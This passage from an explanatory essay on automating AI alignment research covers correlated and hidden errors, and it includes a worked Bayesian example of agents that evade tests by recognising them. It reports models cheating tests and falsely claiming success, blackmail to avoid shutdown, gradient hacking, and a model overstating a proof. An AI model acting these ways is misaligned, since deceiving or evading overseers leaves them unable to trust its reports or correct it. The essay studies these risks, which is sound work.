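2. People's judgement of what the proxies show is systematically flawed.
3. Trial and error cannot safely correct that judgement, because the real test is deployment.

If all three are true, agents have to make these judgements well the first time, and training them to win human approval won't ensure that they do.

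The first premise distinguishes alignment research from research on making models more capable. A company that wants a model to write better code can run the code to see whether it works. Alignment depends on how a system behaves when it could do serious harm, and nobody can safely put it in that position to find out. Researchers instead test its honesty, examine its activations, or experiment on *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to misbehave. The premise holds best for catastrophic or well-hidden faults, since milder ones show up in ordinary use, as GPT-4o's flattery did.

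Bowkis and colleagues support the second premise mostly with the history of science, in which whole fields have rejected sound ideas or pursued bad ones. This is only indirect evidence about alignment researchers, but measuring directly how often they misjudge their own evidence would require knowing the correct answers. Carlsmith notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so some of them must be misjudging it.

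The third premise is partly a matter of degree. Developers can practise on weaker systems, where mistakes do less harm and misbehaviour is often obvious because current models' intentions tend to appear in their written reasoning. If each agent in the chain is only slightly more capable than the last, experience with one is some evidence about the next. But an ability that undermines the evidence, such as recognising tests reliably, could appear at any step, and methods that work on systems weaker than people may stop working on stronger ones.

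### Why a model's errors might be harder to find

Human research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the problem to be worse in AI-generated research. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

The best-supported reason is that agents' errors are more correlated than human researchers' errors. Human research groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, whereas copies of one agent share weights and training data. Even models from different companies share many errors. However, researchers have measured this only on questions with known answers, so it is unclear how much more correlated agents' errors would be than humans' in alignment research.

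Another reason is *optimisation pressure*. Developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 20 per cent of the subtle ones. If training removes every error that reviewers catch, 45 remain, and 40 of those are subtle. The work looks much cleaner but contains as many undetected errors as before. That number grows only if training replaces some obvious errors with subtle ones instead of with correct work. Wen and colleagues' experiment on human feedback suggested that this happens, but the result is disputed, so the mechanism is plausible and the size of its effect is unknown.

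The remaining three reasons rest mostly on reasoning:

- **Alien mistakes.** Agents may make errors that a person wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information could leak in ways that no reviewer would check. Some unfamiliar mistakes might be *easier* to notice because they look odd, and the argument doesn't establish which effect is larger.
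- **Volume.** Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and hurried reviewers are more likely to accept what a machine tells them. Ten papers contain 45 pairs that might share a flaw, and 1,000 papers contain 499,500.
- **Arguments that people cannot follow.** A solution for very advanced systems might depend on concepts that people lack, or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. AI systems have already written mathematical proofs that nobody will read in full, but Lean can check those. Nothing comparable exists for an argument that a system is honest.

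Errors could also spread through the measures that agents optimise. People currently choose most of these measures, such as "performance gap recovered", the score in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. If an agent proposes a flawed measure and reviewers accept it, the flaw affects all the research that optimises that measure.

Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. The developers could count these cases because they knew that no solution existed. The figures therefore show that models produce misleading work, but do not measure how often reviewers miss it when nobody knows the answer.

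### Ten favourable papers

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper it relies on is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that the next agent is not scheming.

Suppose that researchers initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a safe agent would certainly pass and a scheming agent would pass half the time. The agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent had only a 0.5¹⁰ chance of doing this, or about 1 in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is scheming is now:

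(0.1 × 0.5¹⁰) / (0.1 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.0001

That is about 0.01 per cent, which looks very safe. But suppose all ten papers assume that the agent can't distinguish a test from real use. There is a 20 per cent chance that this is false, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. Its chance of passing all ten is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2, and the probability of scheming becomes:

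(0.1 × 0.2008) / (0.1 × 0.2008 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.022

The risk is about 2.2 per cent, 200 times the first estimate. The first estimate was wrong because it treated the ten results as independent. This error can occur even if no individual paper contains a mistake, provided that each one states its assumption.

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
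|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 0.00001% | 2.2% |

More papers of the same kind would hardly help, because the risk cannot fall below about 2.17 per cent while the shared assumption has a 20 per cent chance of being false. Investigating the assumption would be more useful. If researchers could reduce that chance to 10 per cent, the risk would fall to 1.1 per cent with the same ten papers.

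In the original example, the papers may all assume the *persona selection model*, a theory that training selects one of the many characters a model learned to imitate from text. The papers could also be connected through the agents, which may all have learned from the same flawed reward model, or through human reviewers with the same biases. Some connections are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same technique for examining activations. Others may appear suddenly. If an agent learned to manipulate its own training, which is called *gradient hacking*, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

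Safety engineers sometimes use a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram that records which claims depend on which others and how strongly. In the example, the diagram would link the assumption about recognising tests to all ten results, and would give the correct 2.2 per cent. But it can include only connections somebody has thought of. Researchers could also ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to consider, but they would then be relying on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

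### What debate leaves out

Debate and other methods of *scalable oversight* are meant to help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided, usually by splitting a hard question into easier ones. In the original version of debate, the smaller claims together imply the larger one, so a judge can settle the argument by deciding the disputed claim.

A safety assessment lacks this structure because its parts are probabilities, and a judge could get each one right but still combine them wrongly. In the example, a debater who attacked any of the ten papers would lose, since each reports its result accurately. A good opponent would attack the shared assumption instead, but the judge would then have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be false and work out which results depend on it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods don't handle this step adequately. Prover-estimator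 debate already works with probabilities, so it seems closer to what is needed, but an estimator that overlooked the same assumption would still be much too confident.

The smaller questions can also be hard to judge. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to the agent the developer wants to deploy, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Splitting up the question is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

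### Checking the work and checking its source

People often trust research without checking every line because they trust the process that produced it. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluation focused on an output from evaluation focused on the process behind it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader could check its derivations or look into who wrote it and how. Most real evaluation does some of both.

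This distinction helps explain why a model's work may need closer checking than a colleague's even if the two are equally good. Researchers usually have reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer and not merely to satisfy a reviewer. They have much less evidence of this kind about a model. Carlsmith suggests several ways to get more:

- study how models' behaviour on tasks that people can check carries over to tasks that they can't;
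- examine models' internal workings;
- train a model to imitate a trusted researcher so closely that people can trust it wherever they would trust that researcher.

A scheming model could interfere with the first of these methods by behaving well whenever it was being studied, and it might also interfere with the second. It is also unclear whether any researcher has left enough recorded work to imitate. Even without scheming, these methods produce more proxies. Someone still has to judge whether careful work in one field shows that a model will be careful in another, and several studies of the process could share an assumption, as the ten papers did.

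How much this matters depends partly on how much alignment research is conceptual. Carlsmith describes three kinds of research. In the first, progress means raising a score. The second, which includes much of alignment research, is more like ordinary experimental science. People must interpret the results but can test their interpretations, and they have a fairly good record of evaluating such work. The third is conceptual research, including work on how AI systems might become dangerous and on overall strategy, which people have a weaker record of evaluating.

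Some researchers think conceptual work is the only kind of alignment research that matters, and others think it is nearly irrelevant. Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will require a lot of it, but finds some common arguments for this inconclusive. One argument is that developers will need to understand such a system extremely well, as engineers understand rockets. Carlsmith replies that people gained that sort of understanding largely through research they could test.

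Carlsmith is more optimistic about a nearer goal, an AI system that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building it may not require major conceptual advances, and it could then run huge numbers of experiments on better ways to evaluate conceptual work. But Carlsmith accepts that a safety case for this system would itself be partly conceptual, because someone must combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect correlated errors to do the most damage at this step. They and Carlsmith therefore disagree mainly about how hard the step is and whether people can manage it without extensive help from AI.

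In a later essay, Carlsmith suggests that safety cases may be easier to evaluate than philosophy, because researchers can check whether past safety cases for less dangerous systems were sound. Researchers could learn this way that safety cases are generally overconfident, but they could easily miss an assumption that was true of every earlier system and false of the next one.

### Leike's case for optimism

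Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has argued since 2022 that people don't have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike proposed the more modest goal of building an automated alignment researcher as a "minimal viable product". In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leike added that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many important tasks, including alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues' argument casts the most doubt on that last claim.

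*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) makes the optimistic case again with newer evidence. Anthropic uses an auditing agent to try to get a model to misbehave, and a separate model rates the resulting behaviour. By this imperfect measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. Fairly simple additions to the training data almost eliminated "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown.

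Leike also reports that Anthropic's research on scalable oversight focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. The researchers' best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques that depend on reasoning don't help. The 2025 results for extended thinking on LMCA fit this guess.

Leike thinks automated research can succeed anyway. Many areas of alignment research already have a score, and in others researchers could write a rubric, let agents optimise it, and revise it until it became hard to exploit. They could train models on examples of good research judgement. They could also let agents try many ideas, then have agents replicate the most interesting results several times. Decisions that require research taste take up only a small fraction of the team's time, and people will still be able to read and understand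 the work of a human-level AI researcher.

The first of these proposals has since done well in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment on ten measurable faults. But the researchers caution in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

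Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, replied to Leike's post with an objection about correlated errors. Pfau argues that individual scientists don't need excellent judgement because separate groups make different mistakes and correct one another. A field staffed by copies of one model would lose that protection. People also can't isolate the fuzzy judgements and check only those. An agent that writes code for an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and it makes small decisions like these throughout the project. Pfau expects such judgements to become less reliable as models move beyond the work that people have done and written about.

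Leike agrees that correlated errors are a concern, but expects a period in which agents do more of the work while people still evaluate the important results. People could then notice shared errors and adjust the agents' instructions. Leike also thinks that most of the small judgements don't matter much, and that a human-level agent can learn from data collected from alignment researchers.

Human review is probably the best of these answers, but it works only on errors the reviewers can see. Replication exposes results that arose by chance, but if an agent can recognise a test, running it another hundred times will give the same misleading result. The time researchers spend on a judgement is also a poor guide to its importance. Deciding to treat ten papers as independent might take a minute, but it changed the estimated risk by a factor of 200.

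### Errors that people have caught

There are few documented cases of someone catching a model's mistake in alignment theory. One of them arose from attempts to repair a human mistake from 2025, which is better documented.

The mistake was in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), part of a theory about the concepts that different minds are likely to share. The theorem concerns two sources of nearly the same information. Suppose readings from weather station A add almost nothing to what station B's readings reveal about a storm, and vice versa. Someone then replaces the record of the storm with a random draw, using the probability of a storm given B's readings alone. According to the theorem, B's readings would still add little to A's when predicting this new record, and the error would be at most nine times as large as before.

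The proof replaced the measure of error with a simpler approximation that is accurate when two probabilities are nearly equal. To justify this, Wentworth and Lorell scaled the probabilities down until the difference between them was tiny. But the approximation's accuracy depends on their ratio, which the scaling left unchanged. For example, 0.00002 and 0.00001 differ by very little, but the first is still twice the second.

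About six weeks after publication (Lorell, 2025), two other researchers, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, found an example in which the error grew more than tenfold, which led them to the faulty step. They later found examples in which the ratio grows without limit, so no larger constant would make the theorem true.

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier found similar examples by computer but dismissed them as numerical error. One of the two researchers who exposed the mistake had worked through the proof carefully and felt confident of every step, so at first did the same and spent a full day looking for a bug in the program. They resolved the matter by switching to software that calculated more precisely.

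At one point, Wentworth and Lorell were more than 80 per cent confident that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory, but they recovered some of it within weeks. After an evening's exchange with a language model, they had a short proof of a related result. Lorell also proved a version of the original claim using a different measure of error.

The larger theorem that the faulty result was meant to support remained unproved until 2026. One researcher spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable to prove it, and the model reported success. The researcher didn't trust the proof and told the model to write it in Lean. Over the next week, the model found and patched flaws dozens of times, and the researcher gave up without knowing how much of the argument was sound. Lorell, also working with models, obtained a complete Lean proof, though with a constant of 1,771 where the earlier argument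 had given nine. This proof also established a version of the theorem that another researcher had already stated in Lean without AI help, so nobody had to trust a model's statement of the theorem.

People also found the error in the first version of prover-estimator debate. In all of these cases the mistake was mathematical, so a counterexample or a proof checker could confirm it. There is usually no such test for an error in a safety case or in a theory of how models become deceptive. The lack of documented errors there is poor evidence that models rarely make them, because it could also mean that people rarely catch them.

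### Tests that researchers could run

Researchers can study this problem by using substitute tasks that have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose several.

One approach uses tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. Non-experts would evaluate the work with the help of debate or another oversight method, and researchers would compare their verdicts with the experts'. If the method brought the two sets of verdicts close together, it might also help experts judge work beyond their own ability. This is uncertain because the test relies on the experts being right, and the arguments that confuse non-experts may be of a different kind from those that mislead a whole field.

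Completed research projects provide another source of answers. Researchers would choose projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that the model couldn't remember the results. They would give it the notes, code and meeting records from partway through, let it continue, and compare its decisions with those of people. More projects would be available for older models. This would test research judgement more directly than most benchmarks do, but mainly on questions that somebody managed to answer.

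Researchers could test whether agents can combine evidence by asking them to forecast events that tend to occur together. Suppose a candidate is slightly ahead in ten regions, and an agent has to estimate the chance that the candidate wins all ten. An agent that treats the regions as independent will give far too low a figure, because a polling error would probably affect several regions at once. Researchers can score the forecasts over many such sets once the outcomes are known.

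Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers that people could check properly. A second agent would read only the new papers and predict the conclusions of the original ones, and the first agent's score would depend on the accuracy of those predictions. Reviewers would have less to read and fewer connections to consider. But the score measures how faithfully the new papers represent the old ones, so if the original research all relied on a false assumption, an agent could score well by preserving it.

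The most direct test would be for one team to have an agent plant errors in a body of papers and for another team, helped by other agents, to try to find them. Planted errors may differ from those models make naturally, as experiments on training models to correct themselves have found. With a whole collection rather than a single paper, researchers could also build the same false assumption into ten otherwise sound papers, ask reviewers for one overall probability that the system is safe, and compare it with the estimate of reviewers who know about the assumption.
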